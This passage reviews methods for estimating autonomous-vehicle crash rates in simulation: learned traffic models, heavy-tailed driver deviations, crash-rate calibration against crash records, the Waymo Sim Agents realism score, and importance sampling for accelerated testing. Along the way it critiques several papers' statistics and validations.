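*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) models a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors record the position and heading of every vehicle there 2.5 times a second. The model, NeuralNDE, uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to relate up to 32 vehicles to each other, much as a language model relates the words in a text. It takes two seconds of each vehicle's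 positions and headings and predicts a mean and a variance for each vehicle's position at each of the next five steps of 0.4 seconds, plus a single value for the heading.

For each coordinate of each vehicle, the training loss is

ln σ + (μ − actual value)² / (2σ²)

where μ is the predicted mean and σ the predicted standard deviation. The second term penalises errors, especially when σ is small, and the first stops the network from making σ large everywhere. The team assumes no correlation between coordinates or vehicles, so once the network has seen the recent past, it draws each vehicle's next position independently.

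The team adds adversarial training to limit the build-up of errors over a long simulation. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell logged trajectories from simulated ones, and the driver network learns to produce trajectories that the discriminator can't distinguish from real ones. This works well against visible faults such as leaving the road. It probably does less to correct missing behaviour, because the discriminator evaluates one trajectory at a time, and each trajectory can look real even if simulated drivers never brake hard.

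In 100 hours of simulated traffic, the distributions of speed and of distance between vehicles closely matched the recorded ones. The team also checked yielding by measuring how far each yielding vehicle was from the nearest vehicle in the roundabout, and how fast that nearest vehicle was moving. NeuralNDE reproduced the distributions of both measurements much better than the SUMO simulator did. However, these measurements include only vehicles that slowed to under 5 mph at the entrance, so they leave out drivers who fail to yield, which causes one of the main types of crash at this roundabout.

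The behaviour network modelled normal driving well but, on its own, produced far too many crashes. Yan, Zou and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of dangerous situations in the training data. They correct the crash rate during the simulation by letting only a tuned share of conflicts go ahead, as the next section describes.

### The random part as a separate choice

Even a network that predicts the average driver perfectly needs a distribution for how individual drivers deviate from that average. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues treat that distribution as a separate choice. Their network is an LSTM, an older design for processing sequences. It takes 2.4 seconds of data on a vehicle and up to eight neighbours, and predicts the mean and standard deviation of the vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds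 later. The leftover deviation is

r = (actual acceleration − predicted mean) / predicted standard deviation

The usual assumption is that r follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Chen and colleagues propose a shifted power law instead:

P(|r| > x) = (1 + x / a)^(1/k)

Here a is positive and sets the scale, while k is negative and controls how slowly the tail falls. This is the generalised Pareto distribution from the encounter models, applied to deviations in both directions, with shape −k and scale −a · k.

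The team fitted it to human driving from highD and from CitySim, a set of drone recordings from the United States and China. They also used data from Waymo, Argoverse 2 and several experiments with adaptive cruise control. To measure the fit in the tail, they divide the observed share of deviations beyond five predicted standard deviations by the share the distribution predicts. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a higher one means that the distribution makes large deviations too rare. The results for acceleration along the road in highD are:

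| Distribution of r | Tail ratio |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 44,008 |
| Laplace | 11.8 |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 5.0 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 3.5 |
| Shifted power law | 0.85 |

The Gaussian clearly fails here, but the comparison gives the power law an unfair advantage, because Chen and colleagues fitted its parameters a and k to the data at each location and fixed the standard deviation of the other four distributions at 1. The paper's log-likelihood comparison adds no evidence, because its formula doesn't use the data and so gives the Gaussian the same score, −466.459, on every dataset.

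The ratios also suggest that the network underestimates the spread of accelerations. They imply that 1% to 2.5% of the accelerations in highD lie more than five predicted standard deviations from the mean. At five predictions a second, each driver would have one such acceleration every 8 to 20 seconds, far too often for these to be dangerous events. When the team fixes a at 5, k averages about −0.21 for human drivers, and a power law with those values has a standard deviation of 2.2, more than twice what the network predicted.

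| Distribution of r | Beyond 5 | Beyond 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.00006% | Practically zero |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 2.2 | 2.3% | Practically zero |
| Shifted power law, a = 5, k = −0.21 | 3.7% | 0.14% |

Widening the Gaussian would remove most of the discrepancy at 5, where the paper measures it. The shape matters further out, where there is less evidence. An analyst should check that r has a standard deviation of about 1 on held-out data before comparing tails. A power law also needs a limit at the highest acceleration a car can physically produce, and that limit becomes part of P.

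### Checking the crash rates

Chen and colleagues then ran both versions as traffic simulations starting from highD recordings. The Gaussian version had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. The power-law version had 3.1 per million miles, and the team judged this consistent with a real rate of about 2 per million. The test is

z = (simulated rate − real rate) / √(p · (1 − p) / m)

where p is the real rate per mile and m is the number of simulated miles. A value beyond ±1.96 counts as a significant difference.

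The formula gives the reported z of −8.40 for the Gaussian. The reported z for the power law is 0.88, but if that version had also run for 35.3 million miles, z would be 4.6 and the test would reject it. A z of 0.88 requires a run of only about 1.3 million miles, with four crashes. Four crashes in that distance are compatible with any rate from 0.8 to 7.9 per million miles, so the agreement with the real rate is weak evidence.

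Other details in the paper don't establish how long the run was. The appendix describes simulation batches of about 10 million km (6.2 million miles), nearly five times the distance that z implies. A full batch at 3.1 crashes per million miles would give a z of 1.94, just inside the limit. The paper also reports that 80% of the crashes were rear-end collisions and 20% were cut-in collisions, which is impossible with four crashes unless 80% is a rounded 75%.

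The corresponding result for autonomous vehicles, 1.3 crashes per million miles with a z of 0.75, does fit one full batch with eight crashes. That z compares the result with 1.0 crashes per million miles, the upper end of the team's reference range. Compared with the lower end, 0.6, z would be 2.25, a significant difference.

According to the methods section, the Gaussian "overestimates crashes". This is almost certainly a slip, since it contradicts both the zero crashes and the negative z. The finding that the Gaussian version was too safe is well supported, because no crashes in 35.3 million miles puts its rate below about 0.1 per million miles. It is still unclear whether the power law gives the right rate, because the real rate comes from US crash statistics, while highD covers dry, daytime driving on German motorways.

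NeuralNDE also samples from Gaussians, but the vehicles its behaviour network controls crash too often rather than too rarely. One likely reason is that the network predicts positions in a crowded roundabout, where a small error can make two vehicles overlap. The effect of Gaussian sampling therefore depends on the road and on the quantity the network predicts.

### Which networks allow importance weights

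A network only has to generate actions for an ordinary simulation, but importance sampling also requires the probability of each action under P and under q.

A Gaussian output meets this requirement because its density has a simple formula. So does a mixture of Gaussians, which would also handle the choice between waiting and pulling out. Networks that choose from a list of movements meet it too. SMART, a widely used open model, has a list of 2,048 movements, each half a second long, and calculates a probability for every one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, write the probability of a joint action as the product of the individual vehicles' probabilities, just as in the table-based models.

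Diffusion models are harder to use because calculating the probability of a trajectory takes a lot of computation. They turn random noise into a trajectory over many small steps, and many different noise values can lead to nearly the same trajectory, so its probability is a sum over all of them. Networks that turn a single random input into a trajectory have the same problem.

Testers can often avoid it by attaching the weight to the random input instead of the action. They draw the input from a more dangerous distribution and record the ratio of the input's probabilities under P and q. Everything the network does afterwards is the same under both distributions, so it cancels out of the ratio. However, dangerous inputs may be hard to find, because the inputs usually have no obvious meaning.

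### How two early studies set P

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used this approach in an early test of a complete driving system, described in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They simulated six vehicles on a 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They trained several driver networks on NGSIM by adversarial imitation and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 numbers in the networks' last layer. Each test drew new values for these numbers, in effect creating a new type of driver. The importance weight was the probability of those values and the starting conditions under the original distribution, divided by their probability under the distribution used for sampling.

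A driver sampled this way keeps the same driving style throughout the test, which pooled tables cannot reproduce. But the variation between sampled drivers comes from differences between networks trained for the same task. Those differences reflect uncertainty in training, and there is no particular reason to expect them to match the differences between real drivers.

O'Kelly and colleagues drew the starting conditions from hump-shaped distributions that had fixed limits and were not based on data. Speeds ranged from 10 to 20 m/s, so slower or faster starts had zero probability. Positions fell within a 40-metre stretch of road, and headings were within 3.6 degrees of straight ahead.

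*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) applied the same driver model to OpenPilot, Comma AI's open-source driver-assistance system. In each test, a single draw of the 404 numbers controlled all five of the other cars, so they were all aggressive or all cautious. The paper estimated one failure per 10,000 ten-second tests, or one per 1,250 miles. It counted any time to collision below 0.1 seconds as a failure, which includes some very near misses.

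Norden and colleagues also chose the weather distribution by hand. According to the formulas in the appendix, it rains in 42% of tests, and the sun is always above the horizon. Rain and direct sunlight were involved in the main groups of failures, so the weather distribution matters as much as the driver model. Testers could reweight the stored tests to match local weather records, but night driving would require new simulations. Norden and colleagues call building and validating P an open research question.

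### Settings that change P after training

The probabilities a network learns are often different from those the simulation uses. Developers of list-based models commonly adjust them at run time, with methods borrowed from language models:

- Temperature raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. With T below 1, common actions become more common. At T = 0.8, an action with a probability of 0.001 falls to 0.00018, and a sequence of three such actions becomes about 180 times rarer.
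- Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely actions and sets the rest to zero.
- Top-p sampling keeps the most likely actions until their probabilities add up to p, such as 0.99, and sets the rest to zero.

These settings make traffic look smoother because they remove unlikely actions, many of which are errors by the network. But they also remove unlikely actions that real drivers take, so a crash that requires one of those actions adds nothing to the crash-rate estimate. The training loss doesn't reflect any of this, because training uses the full list of actions.

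Wang, Chen and colleagues criticise fixed top-k sampling for neglecting plausible but unlikely movements, and vary k with the network's uncertainty:

k = k_min + (k_max − k_min) / (1 + e^(−H))

H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is zero when the network is certain and grows as the probabilities become more even. Since H is never negative, k always lies in the upper half of its range. Making k depend on H keeps more options in complicated situations but still gives every option below the cut-off a probability of zero.

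Truncation also changes the probability of ordinary tests. Suppose the actions that remain after top-k truncation have a total probability of 0.98 for each vehicle at every step. After rescaling, each action is 1/0.98 times as likely as the network predicted. Over 16 steps with ten vehicles, a test made up of these actions becomes about 25 times as likely. If the testers calculate P from the raw network but sample from the truncated probabilities, their weights will be wrong by that factor.

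Other corrections use rules or a second network. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) trains an evaluator to score how reasonable each candidate action is, from 0 to 1. The paper's method, CRAFT, multiplies each action's probability by e^(β · score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Applying CRAFT to CAT-K, a version of SMART with extra training on its own simulations, reduced the share of simulated scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8% without changing the driver network. In a crash-rate estimate, P therefore has to include the evaluator, the value of β and the number of candidates.

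They made the correction because the recording car doesn't see everything that other drivers react to, which is a problem for any model fitted to logs from autonomous vehicles. If a driver brakes for an obstacle outside the sensors' view, the log shows a car stopping for no apparent reason, and the network learns to do the same. Sensors that cover a whole junction, as in Ann Arbor, largely avoid this problem.

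After NeuralNDE's network draws the vehicles' positions, a correction step moves the vehicles apart. Many different draws can lead to the same corrected position, so the probability of that position is hard to calculate. As with diffusion models, testers can instead compute the likelihood ratio from the original draw, provided that exactly the same correction follows under P and q.

### What the Sim Agents score measures

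The best-known comparison of learned traffic models is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A simulator receives one second of a recorded scene and must simulate the next eight seconds. It produces 32 versions of each scene, with up to 128 road users (*ECoSim*, 2026). For features such as speed, TTC and distance to the road edge, the organisers turn the simulated values into a distribution and calculate how probable the recorded value is under it. The realism score is a weighted average of the results for each feature, and higher is better. The challenge originally used nine features, and the 2025 version added traffic-light violations (*RLFTSim*, 2026). Collisions have more weight than most features (*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, 2026).

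Recent scores are close together. These are from Wang, Chen and colleagues, whose own method is R1Sim:

| Model | Realism score | Collision component |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-K with R1Sim | 0.7688 | 0.9713 |
| CAT-K | 0.7687 | 0.9707 |
| UniMM | 0.7684 | 0.9679 |
| SMART-tiny | 0.7591 | 0.9601 |
| GUMP | 0.7431 | 0.9403 |

*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes a model that lets users control how its simulated drivers behave. The model scored 0.7145 on the official 2025 test server, and the paper attributes the remaining gap with the leading models mainly to collisions and driving off the road.

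A model can score well and still crash far more often than human drivers do. In Wang, Xiang and colleagues' tests, CAT-K scored 0.7647, yet 3.41% of its moving road users collided within eight seconds. Replaying the logs gave 0.56%, presumably because of errors in the recorded positions and sizes. If the average speed is 10 m/s, a vehicle covers about 80 metres in that time, so CAT-K's excess over the replayed logs is more than one collision for every two miles driven, compared with about three crashes per million miles for human drivers.

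The realism score doesn't reliably rank models by safety either. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares SMART-tiny with drivers that learned mostly by practising against copies of themselves. SMART-tiny scored higher on realism (0.755 against 0.725) but collided more often. CRAFT reduced collisions but also lowered the score to about 0.72. Its developers argue that the score rewards similarity to each recorded trajectory, even where the recording doesn't show why the driver behaved that way.

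The score provides almost no information about whether a model's crash rate is realistic. The test set contains 44,920 scenes. If ten vehicles in each moved at 10 m/s for eight seconds, they would cover about 22,000 miles, in which human drivers would have less than a tenth of a crash. The recorded outcome is therefore almost always "no collision", and a model that never crashes gets the best possible collision component. The score could not distinguish this model from one with the correct rate of a few crashes per million miles, since 32 versions of an eight-second scene would almost never include a crash.

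The score is also not an independent check if the network was trained on it. *RLFTSim* uses the score directly as the training reward, so a high score afterwards partly shows that the training worked. A more useful way to choose a network for crash-rate testing is to run it with its final sampling settings, count hard braking, short gaps and short TTCs, and compare the counts with those in logs not used for training.

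## Matching simulated crashes to crash records

Recorded driving contains almost no crashes, so it provides little evidence of how often drivers make the mistakes that cause them. A model fitted to it must nevertheless reproduce that rate very precisely. At 30 m/s, a driver who decides once a second makes about 54 million decisions in a million miles, so three crashes in that distance amount to one for every 18 million decisions. If the simulated drivers make a crash-causing mistake once in 100,000 decisions, they crash about 180 times too often, and if the model leaves out these rare mistakes, they never crash.

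The Gaussian drivers that Chen and colleagues simulated never crashed, while the vehicles driven by NeuralNDE's network crashed far too often. Developers therefore add a mechanism that controls the crash rate and tune it to match crash records. This mechanism becomes part of the nominal traffic model P because it changes how often background vehicles behave dangerously.

### Accepting some of the predicted crashes

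NeuralNDE removes most of the crashes that its network predicts. Each 0.4-second step works as follows:

1. The behaviour network draws the next position of every vehicle.
2. If no vehicles overlap in the new positions, they all move there.
3. If two vehicles overlap, the simulator identifies the type of crash, such as rear-end, angle or sideswipe, and accepts it with a probability that depends on the type.
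4. If the simulator rejects the crash, a second network moves the vehicles to nearby positions where they don't touch.

Yan and colleagues trained the second network on a simple physical rule, in which two vehicles about to collide repel each other along their headings.

They calibrate the acceptance probabilities in two stages. They first use the same probability for every type of crash, run the simulation, and update the probability:

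new probability = old probability × recorded crash rate / simulated crash rate

If accepting predicted crashes with probability 0.1 produces 50 times too many crashes, the next run uses a probability of 0.002. This repeats until the simulated crash rate matches the recorded one. One update may not be enough because the two vehicles are still close together after a rejected crash. The network may predict another collision 0.4 seconds later, and that one may be accepted.

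The second stage adjusts the mix of crash types:

probability for one type = common probability × recorded share of that type / simulated share of that type

If angle crashes make up 60% of the police reports but only 30% of the simulated crashes, their acceptance probability doubles.

After calibration, the simulated drivers had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in the roundabout's crash records. Yan and colleagues report that the second network reduces modelling error, for example in the crash rate, by several orders of magnitude. If "several" means three, the simulated drivers would crash about once every 8 km without that network, and the acceptance probability would be roughly one in 1,000.

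Chen and colleagues object to a crash rate that depends on such a large correction, and offer their shifted power law as a way to avoid tuning. NeuralNDE's network produced too many crashes, and the correction, an acceptance probability, can only remove them. Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the correction was needed because normal distributions make risky behaviour too rare therefore can't be right.

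The concern about the size of the correction is still justified. If the network predicts 1,000 times too many crashes, nearly all of them are modelling errors, and the simulator keeps a random subset of each crash type. The accepted angle crashes therefore have the same mix of speeds and lead-ups as the rejected ones. If most of the predicted sideswipes come from small position errors between vehicles travelling side by side, most of the accepted ones will too.

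The method also has one adjustable probability and one recorded rate to match for each type of crash, so it could match the recorded rates with almost any network that produces too many crashes of every type, no matter how unrealistic the network's driving is.

Quantities that Yan and colleagues didn't tune provide better evidence for NeuralNDE. The simulation closely reproduced the severity of recorded crashes. It also matched the post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. The distances between vehicles less than 10 metres apart matched too, although in a busy roundabout many of those distances come from ordinary driving.

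The correction step could also hide mistakes made by a vehicle under test. If that vehicle pulls out in front of a background vehicle and the simulator treats this like any other conflict, it will usually move the two apart, perhaps in a way that no driver could. For example, cancelling a closing speed of 5 m/s within one 0.4-second step takes a deceleration of 12.5 m/s², more than the 10 m/s² that Zhao and colleagues assumed for emergency braking. Testers would need to limit the correction to what a driver could physically do and then recalibrate the crash rate.

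### Giving simulated drivers lapses of attention

Liu and colleagues add a mistake to the simulated driver's behaviour, then run the simulation to see whether a crash follows. They start from research on crash causes, which attributes 41% of crashes to recognition errors (such as not noticing another vehicle), 33% to decision errors, 11% to performance errors and 7% to sleep.

At every time step of the simulation, each driver has a probability p of starting to neglect one of the six nearest vehicles for a duration t. The driver may then change lanes into that vehicle, rear-end it or enter a roundabout in front of it. Most lapses are presumably harmless, because the neglected vehicle is not in the way.

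Neglect is a natural way to represent recognition errors, but it fits the other categories less well. A driver who sees an approaching car but misjudges its speed may still brake too late, whereas one who neglects the car doesn't respond to it until the lapse ends.

To tune the errors, Liu and colleagues use a matrix that links each error to each type of crash:

simulated rate of crash type k = Σ A(k, i) · I(i)

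Here A(k, i) is the contribution of error i to crashes of type k, and I(i) is the factor that multiplies the probability of error i. The chosen factors minimise the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and recorded crash rates, subject to each factor being between 0.5 and 2.

An invented example has two errors and two types of crash. The rates are per million miles.

| Crash type | From neglecting the car ahead | From neglecting crossing traffic | Simulated total | Recorded rate |
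|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Angle | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Multiplying the first error by 1.5 and the second by 0.75 gives 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.8 rear-end crashes and 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 angle crashes, which matches the crash records exactly. With three errors and two crash types, many combinations of factors could match the records equally well, and there would be no way to tell from the records which one was right.

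The calculation assumes that doubling the probability of an error doubles the number of crashes it causes. This is nearly true if a crash requires only one lapse. If it requires two drivers to be inattentive at once, doubling the probability of a lapse makes the crash four times as common. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that proportionality holds "only locally", so they limit each adjustment, rerun the simulation and repeat. Each round can at most halve an error's probability, so an error that is ten times too common needs at least four rounds, because three would reduce it only by a factor of eight.

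In Part II, Liu and colleagues describe the close match between the tuned drivers' crash rate (2.93 per million miles) and Michigan's (3.00) as "confirming the fidelity" of the simulation. However, according to the 2025 version of the study, they had calibrated the error probabilities on the same Michigan data, from 2016–2021. If the records had shown six crashes per million miles, they would have tuned the drivers to match that rate instead. The match shows that the tuning worked, but not that the simulated drivers make realistic mistakes.

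A validation has to compare the simulation with data that weren't used to tune it. For example, developers could calibrate the errors on half of a city's junctions and predict crash rates at the others, or tune the simulation to match the crash rate and then check its impact speeds. Liu and colleagues compare where simulated crashes happen, such as at intersections and roundabouts, with records from Ann Arbor. If they tuned only the types of crash, this comparison is more informative than comparing totals, because the simulation determines where a lapse leads to a crash.

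### Modelling why drivers crash

Researchers can set the size of drivers' errors from measurements of drivers instead of crash totals. *Methodological challenges of scenario generation validation* (Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues, 2023) does this for rear-end crashes. In its model, crashes have four possible causes: looking away from the road, following too closely, braking less hard than possible, and sleepiness.

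They started from 103 crashes in GIDAS, a German database of injury crashes investigated in depth in the Dresden and Hanover areas. For each crash, they removed the following driver's attempt to avoid it and simulated a new response:

1. The following car holds its speed until the car ahead is growing fast enough in the driver's view to signal danger. They set this threshold at an apparent TTC of five seconds.
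2. If the driver is looking away at that moment, the simulation draws how much longer the glance lasts. The lengths come from recordings of 20 drivers on a Swedish highway.
3. The driver starts braking half a second after looking back.
4. The braking force rises to a maximum drawn from 45 recorded crashes in the United States.

They then added crashes by sleepy drivers, who never brake, until these made up 10% of the total. Drivers already watching the road have a glance length of zero, so they crash only if the car ahead is too close or they brake too weakly.

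Danger rises disproportionately with the length of a glance away from the road. Suppose a car is closing at 10 m/s on another car that holds its speed. At a TTC of five seconds, the gap is 50 metres. A driver who is watching starts braking with 45 metres left and needs to brake at 1.1 m/s² to avoid a crash. A driver who looks away and starts braking two seconds later has 25 metres left and needs 2 m/s². If the delay is four seconds, 5 metres are left and the driver needs 10 m/s².

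Bärgman and colleagues compared the severity of simulated and recorded crashes using delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact. The mean was 10.3 km/h in the simulation and 18.5 km/h in the records. Part of the difference arises because GIDAS includes a crash only if someone was injured, while a simulation also produces minor bumps. To correct for this, they estimated the chance that a crash of a given severity would enter the database:

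chance of inclusion = e^(−4.1 + 0.437 · Δv) / (1 + e^(−4.1 + 0.437 · Δv))

where Δv is the delta-v in km/h. The chance is 13% at 5 km/h, 57% at 10 km/h and 92% at 15 km/h. Applying it to the simulated crashes raised their mean to 15.5 km/h, which removed about two thirds of the difference.

The correction depends on insurance data and on the assumption that 70% of rear-end crashes cause only property damage. Raising this share from 55% to 85% changed the mean by about 2 km/h. Some agreement is also expected because every simulated crash starts from the speeds and distances of a recorded one. This is still a stronger test than comparing a crash rate with the target it was tuned to match, because the drivers' glances and braking came from other studies.

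The results are much less informative about how often crashes happen. When Bärgman and colleagues moved the danger threshold from an apparent TTC of 5 seconds to 3.3, the number of simulated crashes rose from 4,059 to 8,613, while the distribution of delta-v barely changed. They take this as a sign that the model is robust, which is fair for severity, but it also suggests that a plausible change in one setting could have a large effect on an estimated crash rate.

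Replacing the Swedish glances with American ones increased the count of simulated crashes to 9,245, but only because there were more combinations to simulate. The American data had 67 different glance lengths instead of 27, which raised the nominal number of combinations from about 16,700 to 41,400. The share that ended in a crash fell slightly, from 24% to 22%. These counts don't account for how common each combination is on the road, so they don't measure changes in the crash rate.

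The model also starts from situations that ended in a crash. To calculate a crash rate per mile, researchers would need to apply the same glances and braking to ordinary traffic, including the many conflicts that drivers resolve. They could then use recorded crash rates as an independent check, provided they hadn't adjusted the glances to match those rates.

Bärgman and colleagues also tested an automatic emergency brake that Volvo was developing. It prevented all but seven of the 103 recorded crashes, but appeared substantially less effective in the simulated crashes. This comparison is very uncertain because only seven crashes remained, but it suggests that a model can produce roughly the right crash severity for human drivers and still misestimate how many crashes a vehicle would avoid.

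More recent work focuses more closely on the seconds before impact. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, use reconstructed crashes to guide a traffic generator called CrashSim. In two earlier generators they tested, drivers mostly kept accelerating into the collision, but CrashSim's drivers react and brake much as real ones do. CrashSim also reproduces the recorded mix of crash types, partly because it uses national statistics on crash types as an input. Its collection of over 4,000 crashes and near-crashes could help testers make dangerous encounters more realistic, but it doesn't show how often those encounters happen per mile.

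### Which crashes the records count

Crash databases leave out many of the minor contacts that a simulation counts. GIDAS includes only crashes with an injury, and a Swedish insurance database that Bärgman and colleagues used includes only crashes with repair costs above 70,000 kronor (50,000 before 2012). Police records omit unreported crashes.

Bärgman and colleagues cite an estimate that 70–75% of rear-end crashes cause only property damage. If so, the total rear-end crash rate is 3.3 to 4 times the rate of injury crashes. Rates based on police records should need a smaller correction, because those records already include many damage-only crashes.

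Ignoring unreported crashes can make serious ones too rare in the simulation. Suppose vehicles really hit each other six times per million miles, but the police record only three of these crashes. If developers tune all simulated contacts to a rate of three and get the mix of severities right, crashes of every severity will be half as common as on the road. They can avoid this by estimating which simulated crashes would have entered the records:

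expected recorded rate = Σ simulated rate at Δv × chance of a record at Δv

They would then tune this expected rate, instead of the total number of contacts, to the police figure.

The choice of reference also matters, because published rates cover different roads.

| Rate used by | Roads | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, for 2024 | All US roads | 1.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | United States | About 2 |
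| Feng and colleagues | US highways | 2.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Michigan | 3.0 |
| Yan and colleagues | One roundabout in Ann Arbor | 195 |

The roundabout's crash rate is 65 times the Michigan average. The roundabout is unusually crash-prone, and the calculation includes only the short distance vehicles drive through it. If each passage covers 100 metres, this is one crash in about 83,000 passages.

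This makes the Michigan average a doubtful target for Mcity, a small network with six signalised intersections and three roundabouts. Real traffic on such a network would probably crash more often per mile than the state average, which includes long stretches of open road. But Liu and colleagues test Autoware for use in daylight and good weather at up to 30 mph, while the state average includes night, snow and high speeds. The state average could therefore be too high or too low.

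Researchers also need to count crashes the same way for humans and for the vehicle under test. Suppose two cars each drive 500,000 miles and hit each other three times. Official statistics usually count this as three crashes in a million miles. A test of one vehicle divides the crashes it is involved in by its own mileage, which for either car gives three crashes in 500,000 miles, or six per million. If all crashes involved two vehicles, a tested vehicle with four crashes per million miles would look worse than the official human rate of three, although the average car would be in six.

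### Two error models with the same crash rate

Even a perfectly measured human crash rate leaves much of the traffic model undetermined. For example, two error models could each give human drivers three crashes per million miles. In one, all the crashes come from brief lapses, in which a background driver drifts towards another vehicle and corrects within a second. In the other, they all come from long lapses, in which the driver keeps drifting for several seconds. The vehicle under test can avoid most crashes from brief lapses by braking slightly, but it often has no room to avoid those from long lapses.

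| | Brief lapses | Long lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Human crashes per million miles | 3 | 3 |
| Share that the vehicle under test avoids | 95% | 40% |
| Its crashes per million miles | 0.15 | 1.8 |

Although both models match the crash records exactly, the vehicle appears 20 times as safe as a human driver under one model but only 1.7 times as safe under the other.

If H(i) is the rate of human crashes from error i, and a(i) is the share of them that the vehicle under test avoids, its rate is

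Σ H(i) · (1 − a(i))

The human crash rate determines only the sum of the H(i). Any mixture of the two kinds of lapse could produce that sum, so the vehicle's rate could be anywhere between 0.15 and 1.8. Matching the mix of crash types helps only if different lapses cause different types of crash, and here both kinds could end in a sideswipe.

Liu and colleagues' optimisation adjusts how often errors occur but not how long they last. Frequent short lapses and rare long ones could both produce 2.93 crashes per million miles. To find out how much duration matters, testers can set several plausible durations, retune the error probabilities for each, and retest the vehicle in each version of the simulation.

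The human crash rate is still useful for rejecting bad models, such as those in which human drivers crash every few miles or never crash. But it gives no direct information about situations that humans handle safely and the vehicle under test does not. These situations can account for most of the vehicle's crashes. Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often as human drivers, so nearly all its crashes must have happened where an average driver would have avoided one.

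Ordinary driving logs can help distinguish the two error models, because most lapses don't end in a crash. Suppose one brief lapse in 10,000 leads to a crash, and one long lapse in 100 does. Three crashes per million miles would then imply 30,000 brief lapses or 300 long ones over that distance. Analysts would expect to find about 840 brief lapses under the first model, but only about eight long ones under the second, in a dataset the size of highD, which has 28,000 miles of driving.

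## Building the accelerated test from the fitted model

After fitting and calibrating the nominal traffic model P, engineers choose the sampling distribution q that supplies the accelerated tests. If the traffic x alone decides whether the vehicle under test crashes, the ideal q contains only traffic that leads to a crash, in its natural proportions:

q*(x) = P(x) / γ if x leads to a crash, and 0 otherwise

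Every test drawn from q* ends in a crash and has an importance weight of exactly γ, the failure rate, so a single test would be enough to determine γ. Nobody can build q*, because that requires knowing γ and every situation in which the vehicle fails. Practical methods look for a q close to q*.

### The cross-entropy method for single encounters

For cut-ins, Zhao and colleagues search within a small family of distributions. Under P, the reciprocal of the time to collision (1/TTC) follows an exponential distribution with mean λ. They keep the exponential shape for q but give it a different mean, m. A larger m makes short TTCs more common. The cross-entropy method finds m as follows:

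1. Choose a starting value of m and simulate a batch of cut-ins.
2. Calculate the weight w = P/q of each cut-in that ends in a crash.
3. Set m to the weighted average of 1/TTC among the crashes, Σ w · (1/TTC) / Σ w.
4. Simulate a new batch with the new m, and repeat until m settles.

The exponential distribution closest to q* is the one with the same mean, which step 3 estimates. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q*/q) over tests drawn from q*. Because λ varies with speed, Zhao and colleagues adjust the difference between λ and m instead of m itself, and they search separately at low, medium and high speeds.

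In an invented example, λ is 0.1 per second and the vehicle crashes whenever the TTC is under one second, so the failure rate is e⁻¹⁰, or 45 per million cut-ins. The search starts at m = 0.5, and three of the crashes have 1/TTC values of 1.05, 1.2 and 1.5. Their weights are 0.00112, 0.00034 and 0.00003, so their weighted average is 1.09, already close to the right value of 1.1, the mean of q*. With m = 1.1, about 40% of simulated cut-ins end in a crash. Testers then need about 545 simulated cut-ins to estimate the failure rate to within 20% at 80% confidence, compared with 902,000 in plain simulation.

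Every batch estimates the same weighted average, whatever m the testers used to draw it, so repeating the steps only reduces the noise. But the starting value still has to produce some crashes. If the search started from P itself, a batch of 500 would contain 0.02 crashes on average, and step 3 would usually divide zero by zero.

Zhao and colleagues simulated 100 cut-ins per batch when searching for conflicts and 500 when searching for crashes. In the search for conflicts, q made short gaps much more common and left the TTC almost unchanged, because the definition of a conflict depends on distance. In the search for crashes, q made short TTCs much more common and left the gaps almost unchanged, because the vehicle's emergency brake responds to the TTC. A q built for one kind of event can therefore be inefficient for another.

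They also use an exponential distribution for 1/gap in q, although its distribution in P is a heavier-tailed Pareto. With the Pareto values that Xu and colleagues fitted in Shanghai and an exponential of the same mean, this factor alone would give a gap of one metre a weight of nearly 900,000. This probably did little harm to the crash estimate, since crashes hardly depended on the gap, but it could matter for a vehicle that handles very short gaps badly.

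### What the speed-up figures measure

Zhao and colleagues stop the simulation when the half-width of the 80% confidence interval falls to 20%. They then compare the distance driven in the simulation with the distance of ordinary driving needed for the same precision.

| | Conflicts | Crashes | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving needed (miles) | 45,300 | 47.1 million | 47.0 million |
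| Simulated driving needed (miles) | 16.4 | 4,020 | 2,530 |
| Speed-up | About 2,800 | 11,700 | 18,600 |

Much of this speedup comes from skipping the driving between cut-ins. For conflicts, accelerated testing took 364 simulated cut-ins and plain simulation took 5,900, so the choice of q accounts for a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from simulating only about 73 metres per cut-in, when a closing cut-in happens once every 7.64 miles on the road. Plain simulation of cut-ins would also gain this factor of 170.

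The choice of q matters more for crashes. If each test covered 73 metres, 4,020 miles would be about 89,000 tests. Plain simulation takes 6.2 million, which is 69 times as many. Crash tests probably run longer, because a conflict test ends as soon as the conflict occurs. At 200 metres per test, plain simulation would take about 190 times as many tests.

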